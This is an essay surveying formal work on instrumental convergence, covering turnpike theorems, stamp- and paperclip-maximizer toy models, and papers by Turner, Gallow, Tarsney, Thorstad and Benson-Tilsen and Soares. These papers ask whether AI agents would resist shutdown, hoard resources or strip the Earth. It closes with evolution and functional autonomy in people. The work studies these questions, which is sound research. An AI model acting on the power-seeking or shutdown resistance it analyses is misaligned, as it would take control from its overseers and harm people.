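A second family of turnpike theorems concerns how much risk to take while accumulating. According to *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011), the best portfolio of an investor with a distant horizon approaches that of an investor with isoelastic utility. An isoelastic investor's utility is a power or the logarithm of wealth, so a gamble with 10% of a small fortune is as attractive as a gamble with 10% of a large one. A single number, the investor's risk aversion, describes their whole attitude to risk.

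Suppose an investor has $1 million today, needs $1 million at retirement for a house, and has constant relative risk aversion over any wealth beyond that. The safe interest rate is 4%, and stocks return 6 points more on average, with a yearly volatility of 20%. Without the house, the best share in stocks is 0.06 / (0.2² × risk aversion), or 75% if risk aversion is 2 and 30% if it is 5. With the house, the investor does best to set aside enough safe bonds to pay for it and invest the rest in the same proportions.

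| Years to retirement | Price today of $1 million at retirement | Share in stocks, risk aversion 2 | Share in stocks, risk aversion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $676,000 | 24% | 10% |
| 50 | $141,000 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | $20,000 | 74% | 29% |
| No house to pay for | $0 | 75% | 30% |

The house determines most of the portfolio over 10 years but almost none of it over 100. An observer who saw only the portfolio would find it very hard to tell whether an investor with a 100-year horizon wanted a house. But the two columns of shares don't converge, so the investor's risk aversion still matters at any horizon.

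The theorem requires that the two investors' marginal utilities, meaning the value they place on one more dollar, become alike at high wealth. The safe asset must also keep growing without limit, so that wealth reaches those levels. Except for logarithmic investors, Guasoni and colleagues prove only that the portfolios are close over a fixed period at the start. The theorem doesn't cover the last years before retirement, when the house matters most.

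The portfolios typically approach each other exponentially. According to Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, the rate depends on how fast today's price of a dollar paid at the horizon falls as the horizon moves away (shown in the table's second column) and on how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble a power of wealth as wealth increases.

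An investor who also spends along the way has two utilities, one for spending and one for final wealth. In *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018), the long-run share in risky assets follows whichever of the two is less averse to risk, given certain conditions. In two of its numerical cases, the investor eventually uses borrowed money to hold risky assets worth 3 times total wealth, and in the third, 1.25 times. Guasoni and colleagues found something similar for a retirement fund. A manager who tries to maximize the participants' combined welfare tends to act on behalf of the least risk-averse ones. The other participants' preferences still affect how much each participant eventually gets, but have little influence on how the manager invests in the meantime.

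### The agent that always waits

The fourth agent in the stamp model provides the strongest support for the behavioural reading, because its final goal never affects what it does. The philosopher John Pollock published a well-known version of the problem in 1983, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Pollock asked when the owner of a bottle should drink it. Drinking it on any given day is worse than waiting until the next, but never drinking it is worst of all.

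Discounting solves the problem only if it outweighs growth. If the fourth agent discounts by 10% per step, waiting one step still multiplies the value of its stamps by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The value function in reinforcement learning then has no solution either, because a unit of capital with value v would have to be worth at least 1.8v, which is impossible for any positive finite v. *An optimal stopping paradox* describes a similar problem for the owner of a company, whose expected payoff is finite at the start. It concludes that an owner whose decision depends only on the future, and who uses the same rule at all times, will sell the company immediately or never. Similarly, the agent in the stamp model converts at once if it discounts by more than half, and otherwise never does.

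A risk of destruction works like a discount. If the agent has a 10% chance of losing everything at each step, waiting still multiplies its expected number of stamps by 1.8, so it waits. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is less than 1 in 30,000, so by maximizing its expected number of stamps at every step, it will almost certainly end with none.

Other puzzles show how a series of good choices can add up to a bad result. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending one in Hell. Every evening he gets the same offer and accepts it, so he stays in Hell forever. In another puzzle, a bank offers a man ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It repeats the offer infinitely many times within an hour, faster and faster. He gains nine roubles each time, but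 by the end he has burned every rouble he received. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, by Barrett and Arntzenius, describes a similar case where an agent that takes the greatest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than one that takes the least.

Arntzenius and colleagues think that the man in Purgatory makes a mistake by not considering which offers he will accept later. An agent that does consider its later choices avoids that mistake, but it still has no good answer to the stamp problem. It does better by waiting if it expects to convert at some later step, and by converting now if it expects never to convert. No fixed schedule works, because the agent prefers to wait for the next conversion date if there is one, and would want to convert after all if it had somehow passed the final date.

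An agent that can bind itself avoids the problem. It could commit irrevocably to converting at step 1,000 and get 2⁹⁹⁹ stamps. It has no best choice, because committing to a later step is always better, but any such commitment is better than waiting forever. In the philosophers' example, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, and God will expel her from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. If Eve can bind herself, she can safely take only the first million. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, the philosophers conclude that she is rationally required to take each piece, which gets her expelled. They don't regard her inability to bind herself as a defect in her rationality.

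The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that the binding has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve has resolved to stop, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Over infinitely many pieces, she is certain to take infinitely many. The same chance of a slip would help the agent that always waits, because with probability 1 it would eventually convert its capital by accident.

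The problem is much milder when the agent's possible gain has an upper limit. If the quality of the wine after n years is n/(n + 1), it never reaches 1, and an owner who drinks it after 99 years has given up at most 1% of what was possible. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest picking a very large number in such cases. But an agent that strictly maximizes still finds every later date slightly better, and when the possible gain has no limit, even that rough advice doesn't apply.

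Waiting forever also requires endless growth. A one-kilogram machine that doubled its mass 200 times would outweigh the observable universe, so doubling has to stop at some point. After that, an agent that counts total product would keep waiting as long as waiting brought any improvement, which could be an extremely long time. It converts once waiting only makes things worse.

### What it costs to carry a goal

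In the stamp model, an agent with a goal accumulates exactly as fast as an agent without one. A real agent has to store its goal somewhere, and if storing it slows the agent down, rivals that want only growth may take most of the resources first. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future of civilization, estimated this disadvantage in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium.

Shulman imagined two civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use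 their resources to produce welfare.

The Eudaimonians need extra memory to hold their instructions. A probe already needs artificial intelligence, star maps and vast technical knowledge, and Shulman suggested the instructions might add one part in a billion to this. They could even be a short order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. Memory is a small part of a probe that also needs fuel, engines, factories and protection against impacts, so he thought the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light years behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

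These figures are guesses about technology that nobody has built, but the estimate could be far too low and the burden would still be too small for Lumpenspace's argument about crude goals. A rival that saves a trillionth per round needs about a trillion rounds to gain the lead that a 1% saving gives it in 100 rounds. Shulman counted only the storage the goal needs, not the work of reinterpreting it as science advances. But an order to obey later messages would leave most of that work to the systems behind the frontier.

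The estimate depends on the limited size of the accessible universe. More distant galaxies recede faster, so Shulman thought that probes could reach only those within a few billion light years. He conceded that if unclaimed resources extended forever in all directions, any speed penalty would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything else. The slower civilization might still keep much of a sphere billions of light years across. He also assumed that the goal would be copied accurately, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors in a way that living things can't.

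One commenter agreed with the strategy but said that it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Another answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. A critic objected that mutant probes might abandon the goal and spread faster, and that colonists might have to use everything they captured to defend it. The reply to the second point was that interstellar distances are large, and that a civilization that had to defend itself might be unable to extract energy slowly over trillions of years but could still use its resources quickly. The critic later conceded that they had probably been too pessimistic about how the welfare would balance out. The worry about mutation, if right, would support the selection reading, because it concerns which agents survive.

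Shulman's two civilizations would also begin to look different well before the expansion ended. At first, both would dismantle whole star systems to send out slightly faster probes, since this would also increase the total welfare the Eudaimonians could eventually produce. But as the universe filled up, the extra speed would gain them less and less. The Eudaimonians would then spend less on speed and begin producing welfare in the systems behind the frontier, while the Locusts would keep burning resources there for ever smaller gains in speed.

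### How long the goal stays hidden

Two agents with different final goals can accumulate identically if both care only about the eventual result, want as much of it as possible, are patient enough to wait and need the same kinds of capital. They behave alike until waiting would no longer improve the result, though an agent that has to change its mix of capital diverges a little earlier. But the share of time an agent spends accumulating is a poor measure of how much its final goal matters. The first stamp agent accumulates for 19 of its 20 steps, then uses all its capital for stamps.

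The agent may not get that far, like the two machines that the exploding star destroyed. If it has a 10% chance of losing everything between one step and the next, it still does best to wait, but its chance of reaching step 20 is only about 14%. In the other 86% of cases, the behavioural reading is true of everything it did.

A researcher could still detect the goal during the accumulation by changing the agent's circumstances. Each unit the agent holds at step 10 will become 1,024 units by step 20. Suppose someone offers, at step 10 only, to turn each unit into 2,000 stamps. An agent that wants stamps accepts and gets 1,024,000 of them instead of 524,288. An agent that wants paperclips refuses unless it can trade the stamps for paperclips or more capital, and so does an agent that wants capital for its own sake. The agent's goal already determined which offers it would accept, though the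 goal had no effect until someone made one.

The offer wouldn't work on the agent with no last step, because it could get 2,048 stamps for each unit by waiting another 11 steps. The researcher would have to convince it that the process will end, say at step 30. If it still wants stamps, it will convert all 536,870,912 units at that step, while an agent that wants only growth will keep them.

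## Where the final goal decides which resources are sought and how they are used

The stamp maker and the paperclip maker behaved alike for 19 of their 20 steps because a unit of capital was equally useful for making either product. Few goals share their inputs so completely, and some need hardly any inputs. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that the drives serve almost any goal. Several researchers have since formalized the claim, and their results depend heavily on what counts as an outcome and which goals "almost any" covers.

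### Taking apart what the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources from a common pool, some add to the pool, and some are possible only with the right resources. The agent's utility is the sum of one score per region, and each score depends only on that region's final state. The agent knows the outcome of every action and picks the plan with the highest utility.

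The agent is indifferent to a region if all the region's final states get the same score. Suppose some series of actions in such a region returns at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. If the agent has enough resources for these actions without disturbing a best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes some. Under a further theorem, an agent that does care about the region still takes resources there if the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference between the best and worst scores the region could get.

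The paper illustrates this with a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and uses one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region of three 0s and is indifferent to another region of three bits. Using only the first region, it can burn one 0 to convert another, which leaves it with a single 1. If it burns the three bits in the other region instead, it ends with three 1s. If it also valued the other region's original pattern, it would leave that region alone only if the pattern was worth at least as much to it as the two 1s it would give up.

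An agent that also wants 1s in the other region still changes that region. It leaves at most one 0 there, because if there were two, it could burn one to convert the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that people living in a region would probably dislike what a powerful agent did with it in either case. But an agent that wanted 0s would already have all it wanted in the region it valued, and would gain nothing by burning anything. So even when an agent is indifferent to a region, its final goal determines whether it has a reason to take that region apart.

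Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to leave humanity alone because there is more energy elsewhere. An agent that can collect both has a reason to spare the Earth only if taking its resources uses up more than they yield. They put the yield at about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, plus about 100 million joules stored in the living things on an average square metre. They also expect such an agent to trade with people only as long as trade brings it more than force would.

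These conclusions depend on some generous assumptions. The agent acts in every region at once, so taking one apart never distracts it from anything else. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, as a state of some region that leaves the agent with no effective actions. Only final states count, so the agent can't prefer to reach its goal sooner or care how it behaves along the way.

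### Staying switched on

Alex Turner, who later argued that training can make an AI want power for its own sake, published theorems with four colleagues in 2021 about agents that might resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model before criticizing it. The agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state is

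Power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(state) − r(state)]

where V is the value of the state if the agent acts as well as possible from there on, and the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting r leaves out the reward for where the agent already is.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so its power is the average of one such number, 0.5. If a room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them, the power of a state in the room is the average of the larger of two such numbers, about 0.67. If the room has 99 states, it is the average of the largest of 99 such numbers, 0.99.

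Turner and his colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, perhaps with the states renamed. They also proved that moving toward the larger set of futures tends to be the best action. "Most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the room's two states in six ways. A patient agent prefers shutdown in the two cases where shutdown gets the 3, and the room in the other four. If the room has 99 states and all 100 rewards are different, shutdown is best in only 1% of the arrangements.

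Thorstad objects that someone could make the result harmless by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can't leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 300 states and the room has 99, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in about 75% of arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If a defender of the theorems accepts this, the threat has an easy solution. The defender could instead say that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

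The objection shows that counting states is a bad way to estimate how agents will behave. It gives less reason to think that an agent with a definite goal in the outside world would accept shutdown, because a paperclip maximizer makes no paperclips in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow approaches survival through decision theory. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each possible world a random number for how well it satisfies her. The numbers are independent, and each has the same average and a symmetric spread around it. In a single choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. In a choice among four, she has at least a 12.5% chance of picking each act.

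Gallow still finds three biases. One is that, if the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it is rarely extreme and rarely the highest. Another is that Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she sees one of ten prizes each day, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she has only a 10% chance of taking the first.

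She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires and be certain to take the first prize. There are three possible worlds: she keeps her desires and takes either prize, or she changes them and takes the first. If each world is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This fits the earlier argument for goal preservation, though Gallow doesn't claim that the tendency holds in every decision.

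Gallow finds no similar bias toward survival, resources, technology or better thinking. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. In a game of up to ten rounds she has eleven plans, and only one of them takes the safe option at the start. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, a Sia who commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. An option that leaves her more choices later can therefore make her less likely to survive.

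In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats survival as an advantage. A dead agent can no longer affect the world, so only one probability distribution over outcomes is available to it. A living agent could usually get the same distribution by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so staying alive usually does not reduce what it can bring about.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's worlds are detailed enough to include whether Sia died, and she may like having died as much as anything else. Tarsney assumes that being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption suits a paperclip maximizer, which cares about its own death only because of the paperclips it would fail to make. If offered the roulette game with no paperclips to win, it would take the safe option.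 Gallow's description suits an agent that may have a preference about its own fate. So the case for survival as a convergent drive is good for agents whose goals concern something other than themselves, which include most of the examples in the older literature.

### Having more power and going after it

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He considers an agent with random final goals and makes weaker assumptions than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable a utility function is, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He then asks how likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions under four definitions of "wider".

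| The more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every distribution the other offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| The other's whole range, with room to spare in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A copy of the other's range with outcomes renamed, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| A copy with outcomes renamed, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

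The second definition covers a general-purpose resource, such as money or energy, if it improves an agent's chances whatever the agent's goal. An agent would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get such a resource. But Tarsney concedes that real options rarely help with every goal, since nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

Gallow says he would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try for it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Showing that a resource would be useful to an agent therefore doesn't establish that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad adds that an agent usually has several goals. He has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also distinguishes pursuing some power, as nearly everyone does, from pursuing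 so much that humanity permanently loses control. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad argues that their theorems about keeping options open don't establish this.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the probability of achieving the goal, we need a baseline to measure the increase against. Doing nothing can't be that baseline. Suppose a candidate will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Sharadin therefore compares each action with a specific alternative. Doing nothing promotes the candidate's goal compared with sending an email.

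Sharadin then separates two versions of Bostrom's claim. The first is that getting extreme amounts of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. This is true, but agents will rarely face only those two options, and people could make sure of that by giving every agent a basic income. The second is that getting extreme amounts rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal. This is false, though it would be more worrying if it were true. In Sharadin's example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to belong to the middle class has a reason to avoid extreme wealth. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to it, and concludes that this doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

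The gum example depends partly on the words "right now". Suppose an agent wants gum eventually, has a 99% chance of getting it today, and could raise this to 99.9% by first spending a year earning a million dollars. If it cared about nothing else and the year carried no risk, it would earn the million. But a 1% chance of breaking down during that year would reduce its chance of getting gum to 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%, so it would buy the gum today. For goals of this kind, small drawbacks are enough to outweigh the benefit of extra resources.

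This reasoning doesn't hold for goals that can always be pursued further. Bostrom's example was an agent that calculates the decimals of pi and might expect to calculate more of them if it destroyed humanity. Extreme resources serve this agent better than moderate ones because there is always another decimal to calculate. Sharadin is right that many goals need only moderate resources, but the worry still applies to agents that want as much of something as possible.

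### Seven goals and what they need

The table applies these distinctions to particular goals. Each agent has only the listed goal, so the entries show the effect of that goal alone.

| Final goal | Drives it supports | Resources it wants | What they become |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | All of them, strongly, until the last conversion | Matter that can become wire, and energy | Paperclips |
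| As many digits of pi as possible | All of them, strongly, while energy lasts | Computers, energy and cooling | Machines that keep calculating |
| One region stays untouched | Survival, resources and skill, in proportion to the threat | Anything useful outside the region | Guards and barriers |
| One finished task | Survival and a few spares, until the task is done and checked | What the task needs | The product and some leftovers |
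| A quart of milk, as soon as possible | Only improvements that save more time than they take | Whatever is close at hand | A delivered quart and used fuel |
| Shutting down for good | Goal preservation until shutdown, but never survival afterwards | Access to the switch | Nothing further |
| Obeying a rule against theft | None, except keeping the rule | None | Nothing, unless another goal needs them |

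An agent that makes paperclips and one that computes digits of pi can both use almost unlimited resources, but they would use the same asteroid differently. The paperclip maximizer needs its metal, while the pi machine needs a good place for computers, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that machines may be easier to maintain and cool in space. The final goal also affects how long each agent has a reason to preserve its machines and itself. A paperclip maximizer's factories are themselves raw material, so once it has nothing else left to convert, it has a reason to turn them into paperclips, and finally as much of itself as it can. The pi machine's only use for resources is to run computers, so it has a reason to keep them, and itself, going until the energy runs out.

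Whether the pi machine gathers resources also depends on how its goal counts digits. Suppose it calculates one unit of digits a day, and could stop for 100 days to build a machine ten times as fast. The new machine would catch up after about 11 days, so an agent that wants the highest total by the end of the year should stop and build. Gallow points out that Sia might instead prefer not to take any time away from her calculations, even to repurpose the atoms of humanity. Both agents want to calculate pi, but only the first has a strong reason to gather resources before using them.

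An agent whose goal is that a forest stays untouched is a special case of the model with regions. It leaves the forest's resources alone, even if they would be useful elsewhere. But it is indifferent to all other places, so it may strip them of resources to build defences. It gains nothing from more fences if nobody threatens the forest, though a serious threat could justify a large army. The amount of resources it seeks therefore depends on other agents as much as on its goal.

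An agent with a single task has much less reason to act on the drives. An agent that wants to bake one cake needs an oven and has a reason to keep itself working until the cake is baked. Afterwards it may go on checking its work for a while, like Bostrom's agent that makes 32 paperclips.

Gallow's example of urgency is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk. The agent should spend two minutes finding a route that saves five, but it should not spend an hour becoming a better driver to save five. It would have a reason to prepare much longer for a delivery to Mars. A deadline therefore limits accumulation to what helps in time. It can also make an agent careless about what happens later, so a machine that cares only about this morning's delivery has no reason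 to prevent its engine from failing in the afternoon.

### Goals that oppose a drive

In the milk example, self-improvement is a poor use of the agent's time, but it doesn't conflict with the agent's goal. Other goals conflict with a drive more directly. A person who wants to stay in the middle class fails if they acquire too much money. An agent that wants to shut down permanently has a goal opposed to self-preservation, so it would press a working off switch if someone offered it one.

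Gallow also describes a case where goal preservation is counterproductive. Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. If she protected her current goal by leaving both buttons alone, she would never press the left one, so she has to let her goal change in order to pursue it.

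A goal that opposes one drive can still support others. An agent that wants to be shut off doesn't want to survive, but if a guard keeps it away from its off switch, it may need money to bribe the guard or skill to get past. If it also wants to stay off, it may have a reason to destroy its backup copies before it shuts down. It could therefore still be dangerous to anyone who gets in its way.

Rules about how to act work differently, because they exclude a means no matter how useful it would be. An agent whose only goal is never to steal can achieve it by doing nothing, and it can't steal after it breaks down, so the rule gives it no reason to keep running. If the agent also has another goal, such as making paperclips, it still has the usual reasons to gather metal but can only use metal it can buy or find. An agent that instead wanted as little theft as possible in the world could have a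 reason to build up a police force and watch everyone. The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the goal of minimizing theft more easily than the rule against stealing, because utility in the model depends only on how the regions end up.

Tarsney discusses agents that are averse to seeking power as such. A strong enough aversion would stop an agent from taking even a position that improves its chances in every direction, so none of his results would remain certain. But he finds it natural to suppose that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it. These possibilities would roughly cancel, and the usefulness of power would still make such agents somewhat more likely to seek it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of ignorance, because people who build an agent may deliberately give it an aversion to some kinds of power.

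### What "almost any goal" means

Whether a drive serves almost any goal depends on how goals are counted, and there are infinitely many. Gallow's method, which draws a separate random value for each possible world, makes some familiar goals extremely rare. Take ten worlds that differ only in containing one to ten paperclips. An agent that wants as many as possible values each world more than the one before. If the ten values are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of this order is 1 in 3,628,800. With a few more worlds, such an agent would practically never appear in the sample.

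Most agents in the sample therefore don't want more of anything. They might like the worlds with three and eight paperclips and dislike the one with five. Resources have no general appeal to them, since getting more resources helps most when more of something is better. Gallow uses random desires because Bostrom's argument seems to assume that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. His result is a good objection to the claim that convergence follows from an agent's intelligence alone. It is weaker evidence about agents that people have trained to do a job. Gallow allows that such an agent may be more likely to want to do that job, though he puts this possibility aside.

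Tarsney avoids this problem by assuming less, but then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

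| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one outcome it considers bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it considers good. Which position a random agent will probably choose depends on which type is more common, and we can't work that out if we know nothing about the agents' goals. We need to know something about where the goals come from before we can say which position offers more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

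The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the agent that is hard to please would score 1.00 instead of 0.25, and the easily pleased agent would do as well as it already does by ruling out one outcome. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of almost unlimited control, unless their other prospects are already excellent or seeking that control has very serious downsides. It is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can expect to control everything and seeking power is risky.

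He also notes that more power for one agent needn't mean less for others. If several friends all want mushrooms and green peppers on a pizza, and each would go along with any other suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by counting possible goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those two numbers could have been swapped, but he doesn't think he was lucky to avoid this. If he added blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling the numbers would favour a crime, but that wouldn't make him more likely to have become a criminal. His upbringing and capacity to learn moral values made some arrangements of the numbers far more likely than others, and he expects the same of an intelligent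 agent with reasonably good training.

This seems right about the counting, but it doesn't imply that training favours safe goals. Developers would probably discard a system that shut itself down at the first opportunity or never finished its tasks, so the goals of systems in use should support at least some self-preservation more often than randomly drawn goals would. Developers also have reasons to discard systems that steal or take more computing power than a task needs, if they notice. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Estimating that chance requires evidence about which goals training produces, which the theorems don't provide.

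## Whether means become ends in evolution, people and organisations

Nature and society provide some evidence about which goals real processes produce, which we can't learn by counting possible goals. Natural selection has shaped what animals want, people acquire new wants within a lifetime, and sociologists have watched organisations lose sight of their purposes. In each case, the question is whether anyone came to want a useful thing for its own sake, and what happened to the purpose it used to serve.

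### What evolution made animals want

Land's claim that nature makes final values only by enlarging instrumental ones has some support in biology. Heylighen's preprint *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces animal preferences to survival, growth and reproduction. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, and organisms that did this badly died out. Even a single cell separates good from bad in a primitive way, because its membrane lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out.

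The psychologist Donald Campbell called the mechanisms that do this sorting "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection. An animal that finds a poisonous berry bitter, for example, spits it out instead of eating it and perhaps dying. Heylighen counts pain, taste, curiosity, fear and attachment among the selectors. Presumably all of them first helped animals' ancestors leave descendants. Animals now pursue what the selectors favour for its own sake, so a hungry fox doesn't want a rabbit as a means of having cubs.

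But a dislike of bitterness was never the animal's own means to anything. To turn a means into an end, the animal would first have had to want descendants and avoid bitter berries in order to have them. Natural selection doesn't want descendants either, because it isn't an agent. It is only some variants leaving more offspring than others. Pollack similarly calls the spread of genes a "quite mindless" natural goal in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

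Evolution therefore shapes many different agents, and it gives no example of a single agent changing like the man who saved for a library and grew fond of his money. It is more like training, which can also leave an agent wanting whatever usually came before success. So evolution is fairly good evidence for the worry about training, but hardly any evidence that an agent reasoning about its goals would turn a means into an end.

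Researchers have set up cases in which what an animal wants no longer leads to offspring. *Money as tool, money as drug*, a 2006 review by Lea and Webley, mentions male grayling butterflies that chased cardboard discs as if they were females, and greylag geese that tried to hatch an Easter egg. These animals may have made a mistake, so contraception is better evidence, because couples who use it know that sex won't lead to a child and still want sex.

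The original criterion still applies, but it acts from outside the animal. Some sweet fruit is poisonous, and Heylighen notes that natural selection weeds out animals that systematically make such mistakes. This can take many generations, and it removes animals without changing what any of them wants.

### The drives and much else

Some evolved traits resemble the drives. Heylighen argues that competition gave animals an urge to gather resources and keep rivals away from them, and that a related instinct for dominance explains why people compete for wealth, power and status. Fear and pain protect the body, and curiosity adds to an animal's knowledge.

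But these are only a few ends among many. People also want warmth, friends, fairness and the welfare of their own children, and such ends can override the drives. A parent may run into a burning house to save a child. Pacific salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they spawn. Natural selection can favour both behaviours because survival helps an animal's genes only as far as it leads to reproduction, which isn't one of Omohundro's drives.

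Heylighen also denies that an animal's selectors ever add up to a single score. They deal with different parts of a situation, over different lengths of time, and they often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because when one selector favours an extreme course, the others tend to moderate it. If he is right, having many ends gives an animal some protection against any one of them taking over, including the drives, though addiction suggests that this protection sometimes fails.

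Land says that nature has "never" produced a final value in any other way, so one counterexample would refute him. An evolutionary by-product might be one. Lea and Webley point out that a tendency that never helped anyone's ancestors may still exist because it accompanies one that did. In 1997, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that music is such a by-product, a treat that exploits abilities people evolved for other purposes. If so, music lovers have a final value that was never useful to their ancestors.

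Mate choice may be another example. The biologist Ronald Fisher argued that once most peahens prefer long tails, a hen gains by sharing the preference, because her sons will inherit long tails and attract more mates. He thought long tails gave some advantage at first, so the preference started out useful and then grew beyond that use, much as Land says. But in mathematical models from the early 1980s, a preference that arose by chance could start the same process.

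Land could reply that a love of music grew out of useful hearing, and that even a chance preference soon becomes useful to the hens that share it. But then he is claiming only that every final value has a history in which something was useful. That is probably true, but it is compatible with almost any set of final values and gives no reason to expect that only the drives will remain.

### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

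A person, unlike a line of animals, can want something first as a means and later for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Money seemed to be an exception because, although it is worth only what it will buy, people often want to possess it more than they want to use it. Their desire to possess it can even grow as the desires it could satisfy fade. Mill concluded that such people desire money "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end", and he thought the same was true of power and fame.

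In Mill's account, the person still wants to be happy, and having money has become part of their happiness. Similarly, the malaria agent that came to like money still valued patients. In 1900 the sociologist Georg Simmel described a more extreme case, a miser whose original ends have more or less vanished. In a passage that Lea and Webley quote, all other goods lie "at the periphery of existence" for the miser, and every road from them leads to money.

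In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for the process in which a new motive grows out of an older one and then continues without it, leaving only a historical link between them. He thought the newer motive could become the stronger of the two. One of his examples was a former sailor who may have gone to sea to earn a living but still longs to go back when he no longer needs to. Others were a workman who does careful work when his security no longer depends on it, a musician who misses an instrument, and a miser who keeps amassing a useless hoard.

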